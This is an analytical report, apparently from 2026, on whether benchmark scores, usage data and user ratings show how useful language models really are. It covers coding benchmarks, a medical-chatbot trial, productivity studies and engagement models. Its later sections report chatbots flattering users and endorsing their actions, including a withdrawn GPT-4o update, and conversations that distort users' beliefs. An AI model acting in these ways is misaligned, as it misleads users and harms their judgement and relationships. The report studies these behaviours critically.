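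Even if test scores exaggerate how many patches are acceptable, a higher score could still mean more acceptable patches, but whether it did depended on the models. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 issues and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, but the maintainers would have merged hardly any more of Opus 4's patches, because they found most of the additional passing ones poorly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on only three more issues than Opus 4, but its code was noticeably better. Someone comparing only test scores would have expected the upgrade to Opus 4 to be worth more than the upgrade to Sonnet 4.5.

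The models had one attempt at each issue, whereas human developers normally revise their patches after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems and doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The study also didn't measure how long it would take to repair a rejected patch. If repairs usually take five minutes, those patches could still save a lot of work.

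### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

The tests also rejected patches that worked. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model couldn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found that 59.4% of the problems had flaws serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. One problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem description.

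The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems that were hard for o3, so the audit doesn't show that most of the benchmark was broken. But it amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. If models had to fail all of those, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so there would be very little room left to tell them apart.

METR found far fewer errors of this kind. When its maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests, they found a valid patch for only 1 of 27 issues. The two results are compatible, since OpenAI examined the problems most likely to have flawed tests, and a flawed test can still be right to reject a patch.

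OpenAI also found that models had been trained on parts of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. For one of these, its written reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the problem description didn't mention, along with the approximate software version that introduced it. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could also reproduce details of some solutions. Training on benchmark problems can raise a model's score without making it any more useful to someone with a new bug.

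OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken too. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that passed every sound task and no others would get about 70%, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass, which inflates scores even without memorisation.

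Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a survey of 100 chief information officers which found that benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. He argues that anyone who publishes a leaderboard should include a record of how they checked the tasks, what hidden requirements the tests contain and how they looked for leaks. OpenAI published the results of its second audit but not its verdict on each task, so others can't recalculate the scores without the broken tasks.

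### Tests built from maintainers' standards

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, is designed to measure whether a maintainer would merge a patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the 150 tasks in the first version, spending more than 40 hours on each. They also wrote the grading criteria. Some are "blockers", which a patch must meet to get any points. The others cover qualities such as readability and add weighted points to the score. Automated tests check some criteria, and a language model judges the rest.

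One task asked for a new function to print every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and an older command for the remaining lines. The program's output was the same, so users would notice no difference today, but the patch failed a blocker and scored zero because a later change to the function would have affected only the first line. The stricter standard benefits the maintainers, who have to work with the code for years.

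Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, uses more projects and larger tasks. Compared with version 1.1, the reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average. The new version also separates models much more widely:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
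| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

SWE-2 was less than five points behind the leader on the old version, but on the new one it is more than 21 points behind and last of the six. Both versions are meant to measure whether code is fit to merge, yet the earlier scores could have badly misled a practitioner with large tasks.

These scores are a better guide to whether maintainers would accept a patch than a pass on SWE-bench is, but they aren't acceptance rates, because they are weighted sums calculated without a maintainer reading each patch. Maintainers also disagree, as the 68% figure for human patches suggests, so one project might accept a patch that fails another's criteria.

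Changing how much each question counts in an existing benchmark is cheaper than writing a new benchmark this way. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with thousands of open models and questions from a later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The goal was to match a ranking of the models by helpfulness or honesty. For models with at least 70 billion parameters, the correlation between the ordinary average score and this ranking was only 0.04 to 0.20. Weighting each question, with weights fitted on smaller models, raised the correlation to between 0.33 and 0.71.

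The questions therefore held more information than the plain average captured. But the target rankings came from reward models, which are trained to predict which output people would prefer, not from actual users. A practitioner with enough recorded preferences could use the method to make a benchmark agree with them.

### What happens when the public asks a medical chatbot?

A model that does a task well on its own may still be little help to someone who needs that task done. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026).

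Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

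| | Models alone (average) | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and did worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. GPT-4o, the model that did best alone, didn't clearly help its users more. By itself, it chose the right action 64.7% of the time, compared with 48.8% for Llama 3, but neither model's users differed significantly from the control group in how often they chose the right action.

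On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the whole scenario. Participants often left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and only 7 of those users added more later. An even larger drop came after the model had named a relevant condition, because many participants didn't include it in their answers.

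The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they picked from the suggestions only slightly better than chance. The chatbots sometimes gave bad advice as well. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

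The gap in naming conditions may be somewhat exaggerated, because a response counted if it named at least one relevant condition, and a model that lists many possibilities is more likely to include one. Choosing the right action also matters more to a patient than naming the illness, and the gap in choosing actions was smaller. The participants weren't ill and may have tried less hard than people who were, but that was equally true of the control group.

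Bean, Payne and colleagues also checked whether benchmark questions would have predicted these results, using 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the scenarios. The models usually scored above the 60% needed to pass, but their scores on a scenario's questions had almost no relation to how well people using them did on that scenario. In several cases the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer.

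The researchers next replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients did better than real people, with 60.7% naming a relevant condition and 57.3% choosing the right action. They also behaved much more uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action in all ten attempts or in none. Their success at naming conditions was unrelated to that of the human users. A developer who tested a chatbot only on simulated patients would have missed most of the problem.

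Expertise doesn't necessarily prevent this. The paper cites one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which doctors with a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one. In both, the AI alone did better than the people using it.

### Do stronger models save professionals more time?

Most trials compare a model with no model, so they can't show whether a stronger model would help more. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested this by giving 13 models to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers.

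The participants did tasks from their own professions, such as revising a financial report or analysing an experiment, which took about 26 minutes on average. They earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if an experienced professional graded it at least 5 out of 7. Each participant used a randomly assigned model, except for a control group that worked without one.

Access to any model helped a great deal. Average grades rose from 3.32 to 3.91, and earnings from $0.73 to $1.79 a minute. The benefit was much larger for analysis and writing than for tasks that involved several steps in other software, where it wasn't statistically significant. But participants had only a text chatbot, and today's agents can operate other software themselves.

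People finished tasks in about 8% less time for each year later that their model was released, which takes two minutes off a 25-minute task. This is the best evidence here that stronger models are more useful, but Merali ranked models by release date and the computing power used to train them, not by benchmark scores. The analysis also gave the control group a release date of zero months, as if working without AI were the same as using a very old model, so part of the 8% may come from having a model at all. Merali estimated that ten times as much computing power reduced the time by about 6%, but this estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

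However, in Merali's analysis and writing tasks, people's work received an average quality grade of about 4.35 whichever model they used. Graders also marked what the models produced alone, and those grades rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in computing power, with the best models averaging above 6. People therefore improved the work of the weakest models, which averaged 3.3 to 3.7 alone, and made the work of the strongest models worse.

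This is odd, because anyone with one of the best models could usually have earned the bonus by handing in its answer unchanged. Merali suggests that people stop once the work seems good enough, and that they make excellent drafts worse by editing them towards their own standard. They may also have given the model only part of the task, as many participants did in the Oxford study. Either way, a better model let the workers earn their pay sooner, but a client who read the reports would have gained only a shorter wait.

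The result also matters for evaluations built on paid work. In OpenAI's GDPval, experts write tasks from their own fields and trained reviewers grade the finished product, so the test is much closer to a real job than an exam question is. But as Merali points out, such evaluations grade the model's work alone. In this experiment, a GDPval-style score would have risen with each stronger model while the quality of the work people handed in stayed the same. The model's own score is more relevant for a company that wants to hand over a whole task and use the result unedited.

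### Have newer models changed the results?

The best-known result against AI tools comes from a software trial at METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on projects where they had an average of five years' experience. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

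The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. It had actually increased their time by 19%. People can therefore report that a model saved them time when it slowed them down.

At the time, the best models could already solve about half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. METR notes that the maintainers' reviews make the slowdown a little less surprising, since a developer may still have to rewrite a patch that passes the tests. But the models were also early, and METR began a second trial in August 2025 to find out whether newer tools did better.

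METR (February 2026) reported results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less for the 47 new developers (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result is statistically significant, but both suggest a speedup, whereas tasks took longer with AI in the first trial.

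METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI and declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided submitting issues that would take them 20 hours but AI only two. Leaving out such a task removes a 90% time saving from the average. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged more people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took.

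METR concludes that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much. The original slowdown therefore applies to particular tools in early 2025, not to AI in general. The second trial doesn't show that higher benchmark scores caused the change, because the developers had also gained experience and moved to tools that work more independently.

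The maintainers' reviews stop at Claude Sonnet 4.5, although FrontierCode 2.0 suggests that even much newer models often fall short of what maintainers want. The medical results here have no such update and cover only models from 2024 or earlier. Current models would very probably do better than GPT-4 on the hospital records. It's less clear that they would help the public more in the Oxford scenarios, where the older models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given all the facts. A newer model might help by asking better questions and stating its advice more plainly, which an exam score wouldn't measure. Rerunning the scenarios would be a cheap way to find out, since the original participants were paid about £2,900 in total.

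## Do people's choices show what is good for them?

Trials are slow and cover only a few kinds of work. But people choose between models every day, and companies keep records of those choices. If the records showed which models do people the most good, evaluators could measure utility from usage alone. The argument that they do runs roughly as follows:

1. People choose the option they expect to benefit them most.
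2. They know enough about the options for those expectations to be about right.
3. Nothing else, such as a default setting or habit, decides the choice.
4. So the models people choose most are the ones that benefit them most.

Relying on people's choices is attractive because nobody has to guess how much other people care about each quality of a model. The solicitor and the shop each know what they need and how a wrong choice would affect them, so each can weigh accuracy against waiting time without explaining the decision to anyone. But all three premises are doubtful for language models.

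### What developers use

OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives software developers access to models from nearly every major company. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), its traffic grew from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, and about half of the tokens it classifies by use go to programming. Customers can switch models by changing one piece of text in a program, so if people's choices show what is good for them anywhere, they should do so here.

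The Stochastic Parrot's *Smartest isn't most used* (2026), a small machine-run analysis of OpenRouter's own data, compared 26 models' use over 30 days, mostly in October 2026, with their scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. It found no detectable relation. Four of the models show how far apart the two orders can be:

| Model | Index score | Rank by tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.4 | 5th |
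| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 20th |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 27.8 | 1st |
| Kimi K3 (Low) | 17.4 | 10th |

With so few models, the estimate is very rough. A model that scores 20 points higher than another might get a quarter as much use or twice as much, and either would fit the data. The sample also includes only models that reached OpenRouter's daily top 50. A low-scoring model needs some other attraction, such as a low price, to get that far, so the sample could hide an advantage that high scores bring across the whole market.

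If scores and usage really are unrelated, the index might miss what developers need, or developers might choose models for reasons other than how good the answers are.

A practitioner can sensibly choose a model because it is cheap, but that choice doesn't show that its answers are more useful. Token counts are even weaker evidence of usefulness, because OpenRouter also offers free models, and a token from a free model counts as much as one from an expensive model.

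It's hard to say how strongly price affects use. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use, and concluded that demand responds weakly to price. However, this figure comes from comparing different models. If the expensive ones are usually better, their quality could hide the effect of price. A better test would compare use of the same model before and after a price cut.

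Habit may also affect which models people use. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that only 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in April 2026, the last month of its data. Some developers had probably tested several models and settled on the best. Others may have stayed with their first choice because a new model would mean checking the whole application again, even if the switch itself takes seconds.

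*Demand for LLMs* (2025) also notes that a few applications dominate the traffic. The totals therefore largely reflect what a few practitioners prefer, and their end users may not know which model they are using. Developers can also name fallback models, so some tokens go to a model that was not the developer's first choice.

The premise that people know the options is also doubtful. A survey that Ganhotra cites suggests that many companies consult benchmark scores when they buy, so their purchases aren't independent evidence that the benchmarks are right. Experience doesn't always correct people's mistakes either. The developers in METR's study still believed that AI had saved them time after it had slowed them down.

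### What people would accept to give up chatbots

Most people pay little or nothing for chatbots, so what they pay is limited evidence of how much they benefit. Economists therefore try to measure consumer surplus, the benefit people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Someone who would pay up to $50 a month for a chatbot but pays $20 has a surplus of $30 a month.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated the total for the United States. Cooper had wanted to ask people what they would pay for a search. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead asked users what they would accept to go without. Each person got one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500, to give up all AI tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for a month. They then fitted a curve to the answers:

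P(accept an offer of *p* dollars) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*α* + *β* ln *p*))

The median valuation is the offer that half of users would accept, which is e^(−*α*/*β*). The mean is the area under the curve of refusals:

Mean = ∫₀⁵⁰⁰ [1 − P(accept *p*)] d*p*

If the offer rises a dollar at a time, someone who values access at $30 refuses about 30 offers. Adding up the share of people who refuse at each step therefore gives the average valuation, which is why this area is the mean.

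| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean valuation per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median valuation per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Adult users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The last row is the mean multiplied by the number of users and by 12 months. The paper also gives the 2025 median as $2.27 in two places. For comparison, companies' worldwide revenue from consumers was about $14 billion in 2025, so revenue would be a very poor measure of how much people value these tools. An earlier estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), put the American surplus at $97 billion in 2024, against about $7 billion in US revenue.

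Half of users would give up every chatbot for a month for about the price of a lunch, but a minority value the tools so highly that the mean is about 11 times the median. This minority also makes the total depend on the highest amount the researchers count. About 12% of respondents refused even $500. If one user in ten would still refuse $1,000, counting up to that amount would add at least $50 to the mean.

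The figures come from a survey in which nobody lost access or received any money, so strictly they are stated preferences. Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis developed the method for free digital goods in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (2018), and Brynjolfsson (2025) says those earlier experiments gave participants a reason to answer truthfully. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the AI survey may have hypothetical bias, but argue that any bias should be similar from one survey to the next, which makes the growth in the figures more reliable than their level.

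The source of the growth has since changed. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026. The total rose because more people were using the tools, even though individual valuations had fallen slightly since March. Valuations may have fallen because new users use the tools less. In the March survey, regular users' median valuation was $36.90 higher than infrequent users'.

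None of this helps much in choosing a model. The question was about losing every AI tool at once, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in valuation between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Someone who would demand $500 to give up all of them might give up any one for almost nothing, because the others would do the same job.

People also don't necessarily benefit from something they refuse money to give up. A smoker, for example, might demand a lot of money to go a month without cigarettes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their estimate doesn't account for "digital addiction" or the loss of expertise.

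### Wanting less than one takes

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate the problem with a party guest who eats nearly all the potato chips in a bowl. The host has to decide whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or may hope the host will move the bowl somewhere else.

They built a model of online platforms in which two parts of a person make the decisions. System 1 is impulsive and takes the next item if that item is tempting. System 2 looks ahead, and its preferences count as what the person really wants. The user works through a stream of items, such as videos. While system 2 is interested, each item is worth *v* to it on average, and after each item it stays interested with probability *q*. Each item also means giving up *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. Once system 2 loses interest,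 the user would like to leave, but each time system 1 continues to another item with probability *p*.

System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and system 1 then adds *p*/(1 − *p*) more, which cost time and give nothing back. So:

Expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Suppose that *v* is 2 and *W* is 1. The table shows what happens as the platform changes its content:

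| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more tempting | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| As tempting as the user will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer, with no temptation | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The last two kinds of content produce sessions of the same length, but one is worth nothing to the user and the other is worth 10. A platform that records only session length can't tell them apart. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only how tempting its content is, the setting with the longest sessions always gives the user zero utility. Engagement climbs steadily until the content reaches that setting, then collapses if the content becomes any more tempting, because system 2 foresees that a visit will do more harm than good and the user stops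 coming.

Temptation can sometimes be good for users, because tempting content may also be more enjoyable. If *v* rises with *p*, so that *v* = 2 + 0.8*p*, utility is highest when *p* is 0.5. The user then looks at 6 items and gains 6 units of utility. Sessions are longest, at nearly 14 items, when *p* is about 0.9, but utility has by then fallen back to zero.

The platform in this model aims to make users happy and fails only because it treats engagement as a sign of happiness. The model shows that engagement and happiness can diverge, but not how often they do. It also fits a video feed better than a chatbot, which responds only after the user types something, although an answer that ends by offering to do more may also encourage users to continue.

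In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) looked for such a gap on Twitter. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, based on its predictions of what the user would engage with, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

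Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. Milli and colleagues' participants liked the algorithm's selection only slightly more than the chronological one (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they liked its political tweets less (by 0.18). The algorithm's tweets were also angrier (by 0.47) and more hostile to the other political side (by 0.24). Time spent on the site was therefore a poor measure of what people said they wanted, at least for politics.

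Milli and colleagues also ranked each user's tweets by stated preference. This selection was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Each ranking drew on only about 20 tweets, and a larger pool might have included civil tweets from the other side that users would gladly read. Still, asking people what they want doesn't automatically produce what is good for them or for anyone else.

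### Chatbots that agree too much

People also like being told they are right. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models by rating their answers with several reward signals, and for this update it had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this addition, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, it gave the new version to a small group of users, and their ratings and usage looked good compared with those for the old version.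 Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' reaction, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed. User feedback also helped alert the company after the release. Still, the episode shows that ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage can all look favourable for a model that its maker withdraws within days. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help only with flattery that users eventually notice.

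In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how such answers affect people. They first found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The Decoder describes a case in which someone asked whether it had been all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

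In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In a third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to an approving chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who talked to a disapproving one, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the chatbot's answers about 9% higher and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. The effects on people's judgement were larger in the imagined disputes.

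This is good evidence that people can prefer advice that makes them less willing to repair a relationship. It's less clear that the advice harmed them. The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may come from the disapproving one making people more apologetic. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they told this chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They also asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants in the live chats may have been right not to apologise. That objection is weaker for the imagined disputes, where many readers had already agreed on who was at fault. The study also measured what people intended to do, not what happened to their relationships.

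### How users rate conversations they may regret

Records of real conversations avoid some of these problems. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and two research groups, used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude. It looked for conversations that might disempower the user, which it defines as leading someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. In one pattern, users asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner and appeared to send its messages word for word.

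Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting the user's beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But rates were higher in conversations about relationships and health, and even a small share of so many conversations affects many people.

Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. When there were signs that harm had already occurred, the share was well below average if users had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values, which they often said they regretted, but still above average if they had adopted false beliefs.

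The study's most useful finding is that ratings fell when people had seen the consequences but stayed high when they hadn't realised anything was wrong. The lawyers who were satisfied with a fifth of their documents had the same problem, because people can't mark a system down for errors they don't know about.

However, the higher ratings don't prove that users prefer to be disempowered. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. Some of the flagged behaviour is also ordinary. When a user asks whether they were wrong, a direct verdict can count as a risk, but a refusal or a question about the user's own values does not. A person may have good reasons for wanting a straight answer.

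The researchers also tested whether a reward model would discourage disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to provoke such answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each, and used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to pick the best. Giving the reward model more answers to choose from barely changed the share of disempowering ones among its picks. So it did not favour disempowering answers as strongly as the raw ratings might suggest, but training a model to score well on it wouldn't have removed the problem.

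### What should utility mean, then?

Someone might ask a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend, be told that they did nothing wrong, and give the answer a thumbs up. Whether the answer was useful depends on what we mean by utility.

If utility is the satisfaction of the preferences people actually have, the answer was useful, because the user wanted it and liked it. An advantage of this view is that nobody else has to judge what the user ought to want. Perhaps the user was looking for comfort, and would have asked a franker friend if they had wanted advice. But people's preferences can conflict, as when someone eats the chips and wishes they were out of reach, and an evaluator has to decide which preference to count.

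Behaviour alone can't settle that. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the usual assumption in AI research, which is that people tend to choose what is better for them but make random mistakes:

P(choose *c*) ∝ exp(*β* · E[*U*(*c*)])

Here E[*U*(*c*)] is the expected utility of option *c*, and *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula that Arena uses. But people's mistakes aren't random. For example, the way a choice is framed systematically sways what people pick. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even a preference for simple explanations can't separate people's biases from their goals. The formula shows an extreme case of this problem. If we reverse the sign of both *β* and *U*, every prediction stays the same, so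 the same choices fit both a person who reliably picks what is best and one who reliably picks what is worst. We can reject the second explanation only because of what we already know about people.

On the informed-preference view that Fumagalli defends, the answer about the quarrel was useful only if the user would still endorse it after some reflection and, say, hearing the friend's side. The regret that Sharma and colleagues found is evidence that people's informed preferences can differ from their original ones. An evaluator could look for informed preferences by asking users again a month later, but this would miss people who never discover the truth and those whose preferences the chatbot changed. A user persuaded by the chatbot to drop a friend, for example, may still be content with the advice.

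Others would measure well-being directly. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that developers should consider the long-term effects of AI on people's thinking, relationships, emotions, and sense of agency and identity. By this standard, the answer was bad if it led the user to lose a friendship, even if they liked it. But well-being is hard to measure. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising models for well-being, acknowledges that follow-up surveys can be sparse and biased, and that collecting them on a large scale could encourage surveillance. It proposes that users opt in and that companies collect as little data as possible.

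Another risk is measuring the wrong thing. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) gives the example of a user interested in "healthy living". An assistant might try to improve the user's medical test results when the user instead cares about enjoying exercise. The paper suggests that the assistant should ask the user what they care about.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences as the target with standards suited to an AI system's role, such as that of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake in those standards should help set them. They argue that people construct preferences from deeper reasons and values, that some values can't be traded against each other on one scale, and that preferences change over time. An accountant who refuses to sign false accounts is a good accountant even if the client would have preferred a signature. Similarly, we might expect a good AI adviser to point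 out that it has heard only one side of a quarrel.

This view handles third parties better than the other three, because the advice affects the friend too. But people have had centuries to work out what a good accountant does, and there is no such agreement about general-purpose chatbots. Standards also don't measure benefit, since a chatbot could follow every rule of good advice and still be no help. Standards seem better suited to limiting what a model may do to please its users than to replacing utility as a way of comparing models. For comparing models, informed preferences look like the most defensible basis, because they leave the user as the judge while allowing for the user's mistakes.

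### Who decides what is good for the user?

The main objection to using any standard other than people's actual preferences is that it is paternalistic, because it lets someone override what they want for their own good. Developers may know little about a user's life, and they disagree with many users about what a good life is. A company that trains its chatbot to promote well-being would be applying its own view of a good life to millions of people. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which supports designing AI for human flourishing, raises but does not settle the questions of when a system may resist what a user says they want and whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions should define flourishing.

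*Position* replies that users should choose how much the model challenges them, see a brief reason whenever it does, and be able to switch this off. It concedes that choice doesn't remove all paternalism. A more practical weakness is that people who most enjoy flattery may be the least likely to ask for criticism. Even so, a setting that someone chooses in advance may reflect their considered preferences better than a thumbs up given during a quarrel. Following it is like putting the chips away because a guest asked, which isn't paternalistic.

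Relying on ratings and usage isn't neutral either. *Position* points out that engagement and retention also shape people's lives in the long run, and that nobody audits these effects. A developer who trains on thumbs-up ratings has already decided to put what users want at that moment ahead of what they might want later.

The objection is also stronger against some kinds of behaviour than others. A chatbot that says "I think you owe your friend an apology" leaves the user free to disagree, but one that refuses to help, hides information or quietly steers the conversation takes away some of that freedom. Sharma and colleagues are as wary of this as they are of sycophancy. In their view, an AI that replaces the user's value judgements with its own risks disempowering that person, even if this is well intended.

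Paternalism means overriding users' wishes for their own good. If a chatbot tells a user that they were right to deceive a friend, the friend may be worse off too. A developer who discourages such answers for the friend's sake isn't being paternalistic, though it still needs to justify the standard it applies.

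## Can one ranking serve users who want different things?

Even if everyone agreed on which preferences should count, users would still want different things from a model. How much this matters for a leaderboard depends on how much their rankings of models differ and whether those rankings can be merged fairly.

### How much do rankings differ?

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 models in late 2023. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Most people had six conversations: two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial.

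The models' ranking depended on where the raters lived. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. The ranking also depended on the subject. Zephyr 7B did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the reverse. Some of the regional differences are probably noise, since Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 people often disagreed about which of the top ten models was best.

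They also tested how well one model could serve a sample matched to the US census. When the most popular model appeared beside three others, participants rated it highest 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. More than half of the time they preferred another model, but they may not have lost much by getting the most popular one, because a second choice can be nearly as good as a first.

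In a larger study, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) tried to separate the effects of age, ethnicity and politics. They had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare 28 models. Participants chose their own topic and sent each message to two unnamed models at once, for at least three rounds. The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties and gives each AI model a base score plus an adjustment for each group the participant belongs to.

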